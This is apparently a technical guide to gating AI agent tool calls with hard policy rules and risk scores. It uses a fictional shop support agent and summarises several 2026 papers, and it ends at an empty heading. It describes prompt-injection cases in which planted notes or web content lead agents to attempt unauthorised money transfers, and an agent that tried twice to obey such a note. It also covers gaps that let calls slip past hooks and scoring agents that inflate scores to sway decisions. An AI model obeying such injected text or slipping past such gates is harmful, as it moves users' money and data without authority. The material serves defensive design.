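# Combining risk scores and policy rules to decide whether an AI agent may act

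## What a gate for agent actions does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a *tool call*, a request to run one named function with specific values, such as sending an email to a given address. A *gate* checks every tool call before it runs and returns one of three verdicts: ALLOW, BLOCK or REQUIRE APPROVAL. The verdict can depend on categorical rules, which are conditions that a call either meets or does not meet, and on a risk score, which is a number representing how dangerous the call is. Both predate AI agents and come from access control, the branch of computer security that determines who may do what with which data.

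A customer-support agent at an online shop will serve as the example. It has five tools:

| Tool | What a call does | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | Shows one order and its delivery record | Nothing to undo |
| `issue_refund` | Sends money back to a customer's card | Rarely, once the bank has paid |
| `send_email` | Sends a message in the shop's name | No |
| `export_customer_data` | Copies customer records into a file | Not after the file has left the shop |
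| `delete_records` | Removes customer or order records | Only from a backup |

The shop is fictional, and so are all the amounts, limits and scores that go with it.

### One refund from proposal to execution

A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived broken and asks for her £240 back. The agent looks up the order with `read_order`, which goes through the gate like any other call. The model then generates a second request, `issue_refund`, with the order number, the amount 240, the currency GBP and the reason "damaged". This request is only text, and no money moves until software reads it and contacts the payment system.

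The *enforcement point* is the place in the software where the request stops for checking and where the verdict takes effect. Programmers usually build it as a hook, a piece of code that the agent software runs automatically at a fixed moment. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the hook for this runs after the model has written the call's parameters and before the tool executes. It receives the tool's name and parameters as structured data. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the same arrangement in several agent frameworks, all of which hold the call until a decision comes back.

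The enforcement point sends the request to the *policy engine*, which evaluates it against the shop's policy. Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, checks, in a fixed order, that the agent's credential is active, that the credential covers this type of action, that a policy for the action exists, and that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the policy requires. It then tests the policy's rules one at a time. The sample refund policy refuses a call if the amount exceeds the agent's limit per transaction, if the currency is not supported, or if the reason code is not on an approved list. The system refuses the call at the first condition it meets. If the call meets none of them, it goes to a person when the credential requires approval, and otherwise runs.

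If the shop's limit is £500, the £240 coffee-machine refund meets none of the refusal conditions. If the shop also scores its calls, a separate routine computes the risk score and passes it to the engine with the amount and currency. The engine returns ALLOW, the enforcement point releases the call, the payment system sends the money, and the model receives a confirmation. When the agent then writes to the customer, `send_email` is a new tool call and goes through the same procedure.

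All this takes little time. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, excluding the network trip between the agent and the server. The tools typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

### What each verdict does to the running agent

After ALLOW, the tool runs and the agent continues with its result. A gate also needs a default for when no verdict arrives, which varies by design. If a Claude Code hook finishes without returning a decision, the call still goes through the program's ordinary permission checks. The Open Agent Passport refuses the call if a credential has expired or a policy is missing, which engineers call failing closed.

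BLOCK (many sources write DENY) stops the call but leaves the agent running. The model receives the refusal, usually with a reason. Uchibeke's refusals contain a code and a plain explanation, so the agent can tell a customer which limit blocked a refund. After a refusal, the agent can still try another way to reach the same goal, so the gate has to check that next call too.

REQUIRE APPROVAL holds the call until a person accepts or rejects it. Other names for it are ESCALATE, ASK, REVIEW and DEFER. Claude Code has two versions. With "ask", Claude Code prompts the user and the session waits. With "defer", the run ends and the pending call stays in the saved transcript. An outside program collects the answer and resumes the session, the same call goes through the hook again, and the hook can now allow it. Claude Code sets no deadline for the answer, but by default it deletes the saved session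 after 30 days.

A support agent that answers email overnight would need something like "defer", since nobody is at its terminal. But Claude Code supports "defer" only in non-interactive runs, and only when the model makes a single tool call in the turn. If the model makes several at once, Claude Code ignores "defer" and applies its normal permission checks to the call. Uchibeke's specification includes ESCALATE, but the reference software does not implement it yet, so anyone who wants an approval step has to build it into the surrounding application.

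### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The shop could write "never refund more than £500" into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The model processes that sentence in the same way as the customer's email, as text that makes some outputs more likely. A persuasive customer, or an attacker who hides commands in material the agent will read (prompt injection), adds text that makes breaking the rule more likely. The gate compares the number in the amount field with 500 and uses nothing from the conversation in that comparison.

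Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. The program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, likewise says that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce one. His company puts a gate between the agent and its tools. A query that only reads production data might run automatically, a write may need approval, and the gate can block a destructive action.

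Uchibeke ran a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, with high limits and no restriction on recipients, they succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but this result deserves little weight because that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of zero, so the gate would have refused any call. The results are also limited because players chose their own levels and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate. The 74.6% figure is more useful because it shows roughly how often the model failed to stop an attack when the policy blocked almost nothing. The model refused to produce a transfer call in about a quarter of those attempts, so its training had some effect.

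A gate outside the model protects only against actions that pass through its enforcement point, and Uchibeke lists this as an assumption, not as something the design can prove. Claude Code has gaps of this sort. When a user mentions a file with an @ sign, the program by default inserts the contents into the prompt without a tool call, so the hook never fires. On Windows, a hook that watches only for the Bash shell misses commands that the agent sends through PowerShell. And if a hook depends on an outside tool server that is not connected, the program registers an error and execution continues, so the gate fails open.

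A Claude Code hook can also pass the decision to another language model. This check runs outside the agent's conversation, but its result is still a model's output. Uchibeke classifies such screening separately because the screening model can also be manipulated.

### A rule and a score on the same refund

"Block any refund above £500" is a categorical rule. Its condition is false for the coffee machine refund, as it is for any refund of £500 or less, and true for any larger refund, whoever the customer is. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can work it out in advance by reading the rule. If the policy doesn't let any score overturn the BLOCK, the rule is a *hard rule*.

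A risk score estimates the chance that the same refund is fraudulent or mistaken. If the customer has held her account for six years, has asked for one refund before, and the courier's record mentions a damaged box, the score is 0.04, or a 4% chance. If the account is instead three days old and its owner changed the card details this morning, the score for the same payment rises to 0.35. The £500 rule gives the same result in both cases because the amount is still £240. Uchibeke includes this kind of problem, an action within the agent's authorised scope that has unintended effects, in a list of what the Open Agent Passport cannot stop.

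A risk score can be a probability, such as 0.35, but many systems use points, such as 35 out of 100. Points only rank calls against each other unless someone checks them against what later happened. With either kind of score, the policy has to specify which action follows from the number, most simply by dividing the scale at two thresholds.

### How a policy can read a number

A policy engine can take in a score because of a design called attribute-based access control. Older systems decided by identity, with a list of the people who may open a file, or by role, with one set of permissions for all managers. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines the newer method. Attribute-based control grants or denies a request by applying a policy to attributes of the subject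 making the request, attributes of the object, and conditions in the environment. An attribute is a name-value pair, and the subject may be a program. For the coffee machine, the engine might read `agent = support`, `amount = 240`, `order_status = delivered`, `hour = 14` and `risk_score = 0.04`. The score is one more attribute, or *feature* in machine learning terms, and a rule can use it or ignore it. The guide includes similar graded inputs. It lists the current threat level as an environment condition and mentions that a measure of confidence in an attribute may also feed the decision.

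Hu and colleagues also give the standard names for the parts of a gate. They call the policy engine the "policy decision point" and the enforcement point the "policy enforcement point". A "policy information point" fetches the attributes that the engine needs, and a routine that supplies risk scores would fill that role.

### Where graded decisions come from

Most people have encountered a graded check when logging in to a bank. In risk-based authentication, the bank assesses the circumstances of a login, such as the device, the network address and the hour, and requires more proof of identity as the risk rises. A password may be enough on a familiar laptop, but the bank also sends a one-time code when the customer uses a new machine. It may send another during the session when the customer transfers money or changes an address.

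Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, brought grading to the question of access itself. The group came from IBM and the US Department of Defense, and its starting complaint was that intelligence agencies could not share information fast enough under rigid rules. Staff got round the rules through ad hoc exceptions, which took time to approve and whose total risk nobody could add up. The proposal replaced the yes-or-no decision with a scale of quantified risk, which the paper defines as expected damage:

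$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of damage} \times \text{value of damage}$$

By this definition, the risk of the coffee-machine refund is 0.04 × £240, or £9.60, if the shop stands to lose the whole sum. The risk of the same refund to the three-day-old account is £84.

The system denies access above a *hard boundary* on the 2007 scale and allows it below a *soft boundary*. In the bands between them, it allows access with measures that reduce or account for the risk, such as closer auditing, running the application in isolation, or deducting the excess risk from the user's own risk budget. A modern gate that returns REQUIRE APPROVAL in the middle range keeps the two boundaries but puts a human decision between them, which is the slow step that Cheng and colleagues hoped to avoid.

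The probability comes from softening an older rule. In the Bell–LaPadula model, the classic scheme for classified documents, a person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues read this as a crude estimate that the chance of a leak is 0 when the clearance suffices and 1 when it does not. In its place they compute a "temptation index" from the clearance *s* and the sensitivity *o*, and turn the index into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

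$$TI = \frac{a^{\,o-s}}{m-o}, \qquad P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(TI-mid)}}$$

Here *a* sets how fast temptation grows as sensitivity exceeds clearance, *m* is a ceiling above the most sensitive level the system handles, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *mid* is the index at which the probability reaches one half. With made-up settings of *a* = 10, *m* = 6, *k* = 1 and *mid* = 5, a person with clearance 3 who opens a level-3 document has an index of 0.33 and a leak probability of about 0.009. For a level-4 document, the index is 5 and the probability is 0.5. The old rule would have given probabilities of 0 and 1. A second probability, *P*₂, covers careless disclosure. The two combine as *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂, which is the chance of at least one kind of leak if the two kinds are independent.

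Cheng and colleagues admit that such probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future and that a number at least makes the guess explicit. The boundaries can also change. In their main example, a brokerage might accept more risk during a market upset and tighten up again afterwards. In the IBM prototype they describe, this flexibility applied only to human readers, while the programs inside the system stayed under the strict rule, which never let them read above their level.

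## Deciding what belongs to rules and what to a score

The IBM prototype scored its human readers and applied a fixed rule to programs. An organization that controls an AI agent's actions has to make a similar choice for the agent's tool calls, deciding which to settle by a categorical rule and which by a score. Many recent designs use the score as one of several inputs to a policy that determines the outcome. The alternative is to decide by the score alone, allowing every call below one threshold and blocking every call above another.

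The case for using the risk score as an input to the rules rests on four premises, some stronger than others: whether an action is risky and whether the agent is authorized to take it are different questions; a weighted score can let harmless values offset a prohibited one; people can audit a fixed rule and reproduce its results; and a learned score can change with the text it is computed from.

### Risk and authority

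Authority is about whether the agent may make a call for this customer and on this instruction, regardless of how likely the call is to do harm. The £240 refund to the three-day-old account scored 0.35, but the account's owner may be fully entitled to the money. A customer who asks for the delivery date of her neighbour's parcel will probably do no harm with it, so the call might score 0.02, but the agent still has no permission to tell her.

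Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) give a clearer comparison in *MetaPermit*, an access-control system for agents. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note that Eve, an attacker, has planted in Alice's name, with instructions to send the $1,500 to Eve. MetaPermit grades the transfer to Eve as high risk because it moves money, but the transfer to Bob does too. It blocks the transfer to Eve based on a different attribute, whether the user's request justifies the values in the call.

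*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives each tool a risk level and a separate list of authorisation variables that must be present before the agent can see the tool. Read-only tools are low risk and need no authorisation, while tools that send, delete, share or pay are medium or high risk and need some. The risk level is therefore a fair guide to whether a tool needs permission, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone has granted that permission.

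### An experiment that held authority fixed

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a score that measures influence can stand in for authority. Several recent guardrails use such a score. They remove each piece of text from the agent's context in turn and record how much the model's support for the proposed action falls. The score is how much more support comes from the user's request than from untrusted text, such as tool results. A low score means that untrusted text is driving the action, as it would in a prompt injection.

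Ordinary work can produce the same pattern. If a user says "pay Alice" without giving an account number, the agent has to get the number from a tool. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's words were the dominant influence in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, and in 16.7% of those where the agent had to fetch it.

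Those tasks differ in many ways, so the group also built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. Each case has two versions with the same user permission, action, effect and needed value, but the value comes from the user's request in one and from a legitimate tool result in the other. Moving the value from the request to the tool result shifted the score towards the attack side in all 24 cases, with both models that computed it. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. At a threshold of zero, this harmless change turned a pass into a flag in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

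The next test removed the authority by changing the recipient from Alice to Mallory. The unauthorised action scored worse than the authorised one on average, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score carries information about attacks. But the earlier, harmless change of source had moved the score more, on average by a further 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

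A well-chosen threshold might still separate the two kinds of action, so Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change a verdict:

| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, threshold at zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, threshold at zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
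| Gemma, no harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Gemma, best balance in the sweep | 0 of 48 | 19 of 48 |

The threshold in the last row also flags 7 of the 96 conditions in the wider harmless set, a small drawback that the table doesn't show. If a gate using this score is set to flag no harmless cases, it misses 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

The group then tested the influence idea in AttriGuard, a published defence that generates a reference version of each call while limiting the influence of outside text. A proposed call that exactly matches its reference runs automatically, and other calls can go to a later review. Over 240 runs of each kind, 57.5% of the unauthorised calls passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. The later review was stricter on unauthorised calls, blocking 86 of the 101 that reached it, compared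 with 112 of 169 authorised calls. But too few unauthorised calls reached the review for this to help much. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of unauthorised calls and 47.1% of authorised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (unauthorised minus authorised) runs from −36.3 to +14.6 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that AttriGuard is harder on authorised calls, but it also gives no clear sign that AttriGuard is harder on unauthorised ones. For any gate with an approval step, which calls go to review matters as much as how strict the reviewer is.

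Influence scores can still be useful. In live runs on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard cut the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The evidence from the matched cases is also limited. Ahad and colleagues constructed the cases for the purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem arises in deployment. The group also supplied the unauthorised actions to the scoring models instead of waiting for an agent to choose them. They reconstructed the score from the published description of a guardrail called CausalArmor, whose code was unavailable. A different kind of score, such as a fraud score based on account age and courier records, might behave differently.

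But the shop's agent will face the same situation when a customer writes "email me the receipt" without giving an address. The agent then has to take the address from `read_order`, and an influence score will count that against the email. A rule can directly check whether the email is authorized by comparing the recipient with the address on the order.

### Offsetting a prohibited value

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) defines the risk of a call, *R*, as a weighted sum of the risks of the tool (*T*), its arguments (*A*) and the context (*C*), and requires approval when *R* reaches a threshold:

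$$R = w_1 T + w_2 A + w_3 C$$

Suppose the shop sets the weights at 0.3 for the tool, 0.4 for the arguments and 0.3 for the context, and the threshold at 0.6. The agent proposes to export customer data to an address outside the company, which the shop forbids, so the arguments get the maximum risk of 1. The tool gets 0.4, and the context gets 0 because the request came in office hours from a long-standing customer. The sum is 0.12 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.52, so the forbidden export runs because the low scores for the tool and context keep the total below the threshold.

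The premise is true of this sum but not of every score. An engineer can raise the weight on the arguments to 0.6, so that their worst value reaches the threshold alone. Or the score can take the maximum of its parts, as *AgentTrust* (2026) does when several of its rules match one action. Either change lets one factor decide the outcome regardless of the others. That is effectively a hard rule, and it is easier to check when written as one. The policy examples in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* use separate conditions to deny a file path outside the agent's workspace, whatever the sum.

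de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, reached a similar arrangement for a different problem, an agent at a bank that scores options for a person to choose from. Their system removes every option that breaks an explicit constraint before it uses any scores. It then applies a minimum to each dimension separately, so that high utility cannot make up for poor stability.

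### Auditing a rule and auditing a formula

An auditor can repeat and reconstruct a rule's verdict, and can do the same with some scores. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) adds up fixed points for the type of action, the resource, the context, the agent's recent history and any anomalies. It uses no machine learning, and anyone with the request and the stored state can recompute the total. *CARE* (2026), which checks shell commands, describes its weighted sum as an "auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability".

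So the useful distinction here is between fixed functions and learned ones, and a points score can be fixed, just as a rule is. But an audit can settle less about a score than about a rule. Suppose a bad refund went through with 38 points, just inside the range that runs automatically. The auditor can confirm that the points were added correctly, but can't tell from the log whether a recent denial should have counted for 20 points or 25, because that is a question about the score's design. The head of customer service can approve a rule such as "No refund above £500" in advance without knowing any weights.

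When rules use only a few discrete attributes, a reviewer can also list every possible case. MetaPermit's five attributes take 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 values, so a reviewer could check the verdicts for all 96 combinations in an afternoon. With a continuous score, a reviewer can't do this until the policy divides the score into bands.

### Scores that move with the text they read

A learned score has weaknesses that a fixed formula lacks, such as that it may not follow the policy. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify agent actions against written policies, then edited the policies without retraining the model. When they tightened a data-retention limit from 90 days to 30, the model's compliant-or-violation output stayed at "compliant" in all six cases where the right answer had changed. A separate safe-or-unsafe output got those six right but marked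 six permitted 14-day retentions as unsafe. In another test, with 24 actions, reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy from 95.83% to 75.00%. These test sets are small, and the group built them by hand. Still, changing 90 to 30 in a coded rule always takes effect on the next call.

The other weakness is manipulation. A language model that judges whether Alice's agent may pay Eve also reads Eve's note, which could be written to influence the verdict. Ma and colleagues therefore have the model only fill in the five attributes, each from a fixed list of values, and an ordered set of written rules turns them into a verdict. One of the attributes is a risk grade, high or low, so MetaPermit is a working example of a score used as a feature. Its decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that issued the verdict itself, and no malicious call got through in tests with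 five standard attack templates.

An agent should not supply the risk score used to decide whether it may act, because self-supplied scores are the most exposed to manipulation. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz attacked their own selection system by having the scoring agent exaggerate the scores of favoured options, which succeeded in 83.3% of runs. Setting every score just above the known minimum succeeded in 74.8%. The pool of options was small and most configurations had few runs, so the exact rates mean little.

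Fixed rules can still receive false inputs. A rule that allows refunds with the reason code "damaged" relies on the customer's claim, as relayed by the model. MetaPermit's rules are fixed, but a model supplies the attributes, and only two of the five depend solely on the user's request. Fixing the rules protects how the verdict is derived from the inputs, but not the inputs themselves. Hard rules are most reliable when they test values that the payment or mail system will itself use, such as the amount and the recipient. An attacker may persuade the model to change the amount, but the gate still compares £500 with the amount that will leave the account.

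### Two designs that separate diagnosis from decision

Better engineering can fix many of the problems with scores. Taking the maximum of the component scores keeps low risks from offsetting a high one, and assigning fixed points makes the score repeatable. Neither change adds information about whether a call is permitted, so some designs separate the diagnosis of a call from the decision about it. In *POLAR* (2026), for instance, the operator chooses whether a given finding about a call leads to a veto, a request for the user's consent or only a log entry.

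Jev-Guard goes further by deciding whether the agent may act without using the safety diagnosis. Its model first produces that diagnosis under whichever policy fits the action. A separate call to the same model then chooses between allow, ask and block, using the user's goal, the proposed action, the authorised scope and a default policy. Hu, Jing and colleagues give the example of an authorised phishing investigation, where the content is malicious and the "unsafe" label is correct, but the investigator should still save the file. The same applies in the shop when a customer forwards a fake delivery notice and the agent needs to send it on to the fraud team.

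Explicit rules about scope take precedence over the permission judgment because a model produces that judgment. A score below 0.55 changes "allow" to "ask". One drawback of separating the diagnostic policies from the gate is that tightening a policy changes the warnings but not the gate decisions.

Hu, Jing and colleagues can't show that the design makes agents safer. In simulated tasks, they found no policy violations in the 48 attacks they could check, but they also found none without a guard. Jev-Guard's gate took 1.33 seconds of review per normal task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a larger language model in the same role. The agent finished 51 of 64 normal tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the larger model, a difference that could be due to chance.

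Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, describe a protocol for payments by people and software agents in which the risk tier and the outcome are independent. A rules engine returns true or false for each condition and does no risk scoring. Another component assigns one of three risk tiers, which sets how much verification the payment needs, for example whether a recent sanctions check will do or the system must run a new one. A high-risk payment can go ahead once it has passed the extra checks. A low-risk payment fails if it breaks a definite condition. The final test joins its conditions with "and":

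$$\text{MayExecute} = \text{identity} \wedge \text{authority} \wedge \text{compliance} \wedge \text{scope} \wedge \text{approvals} \wedge \text{budget}$$

When rules are joined by AND, one false term makes the whole expression false, so nothing can offset a missing permission. If an agent may make payments of up to $5,000, a payment of $5,001 fails however safe it looks.

This white paper comes from ChainIT, the company that sells the system, and reports no tests. According to the paper, the rules engine is in production, the component that assigns tiers is still in development, and the interface that feeds the compliance result into the final decision is only a proposal. The paper is evidence that someone can specify such a separation in detail, but not yet that the separation works well.

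### Where rules fall short

Rules cover only what their authors foresaw. *AgentTrust* ships with 170 rules and 42 patterns for spotting risky features in an action. When none of them match, it returns a default verdict, typically ALLOW, which leaves it weakest against attacks that nobody has thought of. An operator can change the default to REVIEW, but then a person has to review every harmless action that matches nothing.

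A rule can also check only the fields its author named. Alice's transfer to Bob and the transfer to Eve look the same at the tool level, so a fixed policy needs a separate rule for every legitimate payee. Ma and colleagues argue that this cannot scale to open-ended requests, and that agents under such a policy fail at tasks its writers did not anticipate. MetaPermit completed up to 109% more tasks than two earlier defences that confine agents to planned steps. Ma's group ran that comparison itself, on two open-weight models, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

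People then respond to the gaps by writing rules that are too broad. After approving forty small refunds in a morning, a manager writes "allow `issue_refund`" and forgets that this also allows fraudulent refunds. A nervous manager blocks every email to a new address, including emails to customers who have just changed theirs.

The usual approach is to keep the rules few and use the score for cases they don't cover. A score can grade a refund that no rule mentions, using account age, courier records and other circumstances that would take hundreds of rules to spell out. But this approach leaves those cases to the component that an attacker can most easily influence.

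The division therefore works only under two conditions. First, the rules must cover any action whose worst outcome the shop could not bear, even if they block some legitimate actions, so that a wrong score can cause only limited harm. Second, a missing or invalid score must not result in ALLOW. MetaPermit meets the second condition with a final rule that denies any call the earlier rules did not match, including calls for which the model's output was incomplete.

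### Sorting the support agent's actions

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without a person (autonomous), medium-risk actions run while an operator is told (notify), and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval (approve). AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies in Cedar, a policy language, so that a gateway enforces them before the agent can act.

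The scheme has no tier for actions that the agent must never take. AWS leaves those to an automated filter that runs before human review. It also treats every irreversible action as needing approval, and since nobody can unsend an email, a literal reading would put each of the support agent's replies in front of a person. The shop can keep the tiers and add a question about permission in front of them:

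1. Split each tool into the kinds of call that differ in what they can do. An export to the shop's own storage and an export to an outside address need separate rows.
2. Ask whether the agent may ever make this kind of call. If not, write a rule that returns BLOCK and stop there.
3. Ask whether the shop can undo the call, and at what cost.
4. Estimate the worst that one such call could do, in money or in the number of customers affected.
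5. Ask whether the same verdict is right for every call of this kind. If so, write a rule. If the right verdict depends on circumstances and the worst outcome is bearable, use the score.

For the support agent, the result might look like this:

| Proposed call | May the agent do it? | Can the shop undo it? | Worst outcome of one call | AWS tier | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order`, the customer's own order | Yes | Nothing to undo | Negligible | Autonomous | Rule: ALLOW |
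| `read_order`, someone else's order | No | No | One customer's privacy | None | Rule: BLOCK |
| `issue_refund`, up to £500 to the original card | Yes | Rarely | £500 | Approve | **Score** |
| `issue_refund`, above £500 | No | Rarely | The full amount | None | Rule: BLOCK |
| `send_email`, to the address on the order | Yes | No | A wrong promise to one customer | Approve | **Score** |
| `send_email`, to any other address | No | No | Leaked order details | None | Rule: BLOCK |
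| `export_customer_data`, to the shop's storage | With staff consent | Yes, until the file leaves | Many customers' data | Approve | Rule: REQUIRE APPROVAL |
| `export_customer_data`, to an outside address | No | No | Many customers' data | None | Rule: BLOCK |
| `delete_records`, one duplicate order | Yes | From a backup | One lost order | Notify | **Score** |
| `delete_records`, a customer's whole history | With staff consent | From a backup | One customer's records | Approve | Rule: REQUIRE APPROVAL |
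| `delete_records`, several customers at once | No | From a backup, slowly | The customer database | None | Rule: BLOCK |

Eight of the eleven rows use a rule, but the three that use the score probably account for much of the agent's daily work. In those three, the shop has already decided that the agent may act and has capped the loss from a single call, so it needs the score only to check whether a particular refund, email or deletion looks right. The gate's three verdicts don't include AWS's notify tier, so the shop would implement that tier as ALLOW plus a message to staff.

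The shop will need to revise the table once the agent is in use. If reviewers keep giving the same answer to one recognisable kind of scored call, such as refunds for parcels the courier has confirmed as lost, the shop can give that kind its own row and a rule.

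## Building the risk score

The shop first has to decide what the score means for the three kinds of call that depend on it. That choice determines where it can set a threshold and how anyone could find out that the score is wrong.

### Probability, expected loss and points

The £240 refund to the three-day-old account has a 0.35 probability of harm, so the expected loss is 0.35 × £240, or £84. On a points scale, the shop might give every refund 30 points, add 20 if the account is less than a week old and add 10 if the card details changed that day, for a total of 60 for this refund.

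Suppose the shop requires approval when the probability is 0.50 or higher. The refund's probability is below that, so it runs without approval. If someone copies the threshold to the points scale as 50, the same refund goes to a reviewer. A threshold of £50 on expected loss would also send it to a reviewer.

The scales can rank calls differently, so a more careful conversion doesn't solve the problem. A £480 refund to a year-old account with a 0.20 chance of harm has an expected loss of £96. It is less likely to cause harm than the £240 refund, but it costs the shop more on average. A probability threshold of 0.30 holds only the £240 refund, whereas any expected-loss threshold that holds the £240 refund also holds the £480 one.

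Expected loss suits refunds, where the harm is a sum of money. For an email that makes a wrong promise, someone first has to estimate the harm in money. A points scale avoids that estimate, but a score of 60 has no meaning outside the shop's own scale.

On some scales, a higher score means less risk. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade agents' actions from 0 to 3, with 3 the safest. The grade covers both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a middle grade could mean that minor harm is likely or that severe harm is possible but unlikely. A policy that treats those two cases differently needs separate scores for likelihood and severity.

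### Adding fixed points

*Agent Control Protocol*, a draft standard first released in March 2026, computes its risk score (RS) as a capped sum:

$$RS = \min(100,\; B + F_{res} + F_{ctx} + F_{hist} + F_{anom})$$

*B* is the baseline for the type of action, and the history term covers the last 24 hours. The specification gives these example values:

| Term | Example values |
|---|---|
| Baseline *B* | Any read 0; payment 35 |
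| Resource | Public 0; sensitive 15; restricted 45 |
| Context | Outside office hours 15; non-corporate network address 20 |
| History | Unusual frequency 15; recent denial 20 |
| Anomaly | Up to 30 |

At the standard autonomy level, the protocol approves calls scoring up to 39 points, escalates those scoring 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those scoring 70 or more. It denies every call from an agent at autonomy level 0.

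Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund at ten in the evening and the shop classes customer accounts as sensitive. The score is the baseline of 35, plus 15 for the late hour and 15 for the sensitive account. That makes 65, so a person has to approve the refund. The same refund at noon scores 50 and still needs approval. If the gate denied one of the agent's calls that afternoon, the evening refund scores 85 and the protocol denies it. With these values, no refund from a sensitive account could run without approval, so the shop would have to lower the baseline to allow any.

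The customer's account age and the size of the refund don't affect the result. In a demonstration in the specification, a small open model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, read a weather report in which the tester had planted an instruction to transfer 9,999 to an attacker, and twice tried to obey it. Both transfers scored 35 + 45 = 80, because the account was restricted, and the protocol denied them. The protocol then denied a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, which also scored 80. The specification suggests classing a personal savings account as sensitive, which would lower the score to 50 and refer the decision to a person. But an attacker's transfer from that account would also score 50.

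Adding up the points also ranks different kinds of action against each other, and somebody should check that ranking before relying on it. Reading a restricted file outside office hours scores 60, while paying money from a sensitive account at midday scores 50. That order might be right for a hospital but wrong for a shop. The formula also doesn't account for how often such calls cause harm.

### Weights and multipliers

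*Guardrails as Infrastructure* uses weights instead of points. Its score is the weighted sum of tool, argument and context risk that let the forbidden export through. The paper doesn't give values for the weights or the approval threshold. A sample log entry includes a score of 0.71 for overwriting a configuration file but not the three components, so a reader can't recompute it.

The paper reports a test that replayed recorded tool calls with simulated tools in 225 runs and made some of the calls unsafe. Checks on data types and lists of permitted tools blocked none of the unsafe calls, while limits on arguments and budgets blocked 59.7%. The strictest policy, which added approvals based on the risk score and removed secrets from tool outputs, blocked 68.1%. That increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and the test can't separate the effect of the score from that of the redaction.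 Nearly all the protection that the test could detect came from rules, but task success fell from 35.6% to 13.3% when the limits were added.

Quadri (2026), in *KYA* (short for "Know Your Agents"), scores the agent's configuration instead of the individual call. The score starts with a sum *A* of points for what the agent can do and who supervises it. Certain dangerous combinations then multiply the sum:

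$$S = \min\Big(100,\; A \cdot \min\big(2,\; \textstyle\prod_i m_i\big)\Big)$$

Each multiplier *m* is at least 1, so a combination can raise the score but never lower it. Scores from 0 to 29 are low, 30 to 59 medium, 60 to 84 high, and 85 or more critical.

The support agent starts with 5 points. Three tools that change something add 12, two tools that need administrator rights add 16, write access adds 6, personal data adds 15, and partial human oversight adds 10. With every other factor at zero, the agent scores 64, which is high. If the shop removed the oversight, that factor would rise from 10 to 30 and the sum to 84. A multiplier of 1.3 for an unsupervised agent with write access in production would then push the score above the cap, so the final score would be 100.

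Quadri's way of combining the factors is also useful for call scores. For data sensitivity, only the highest value counts, because an agent that handles medical records is no riskier for also handling public ones. Capabilities add up, because an agent that can both run code and open a command shell is riskier than one that can do only one of these. Multipliers cover cases that the other two methods miss, such as running code on input from users. In a test on six agent configurations, the multipliers moved two into a higher band, raising one score from 63 to 94.

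The risk score of 64 applies to the agent as a whole, so it is the same for `read_order` and `delete_records`. The shop could use it to decide how closely to supervise the agent, but not whether to allow a particular refund.

The weights come from governance literature, in-house attack tests and expert judgement. Quadri doesn't claim they are the best and leaves calibration to future work. One worked example, a bank's loan-review agent, is hard to reproduce. Its listed additions total 68, which a multiplier of 1.25 would raise to 85, but the reported score is 77. Credits that the example omits could explain the difference, but an additive score is easy to audit only if the log includes every term.

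### Checking a score against outcomes

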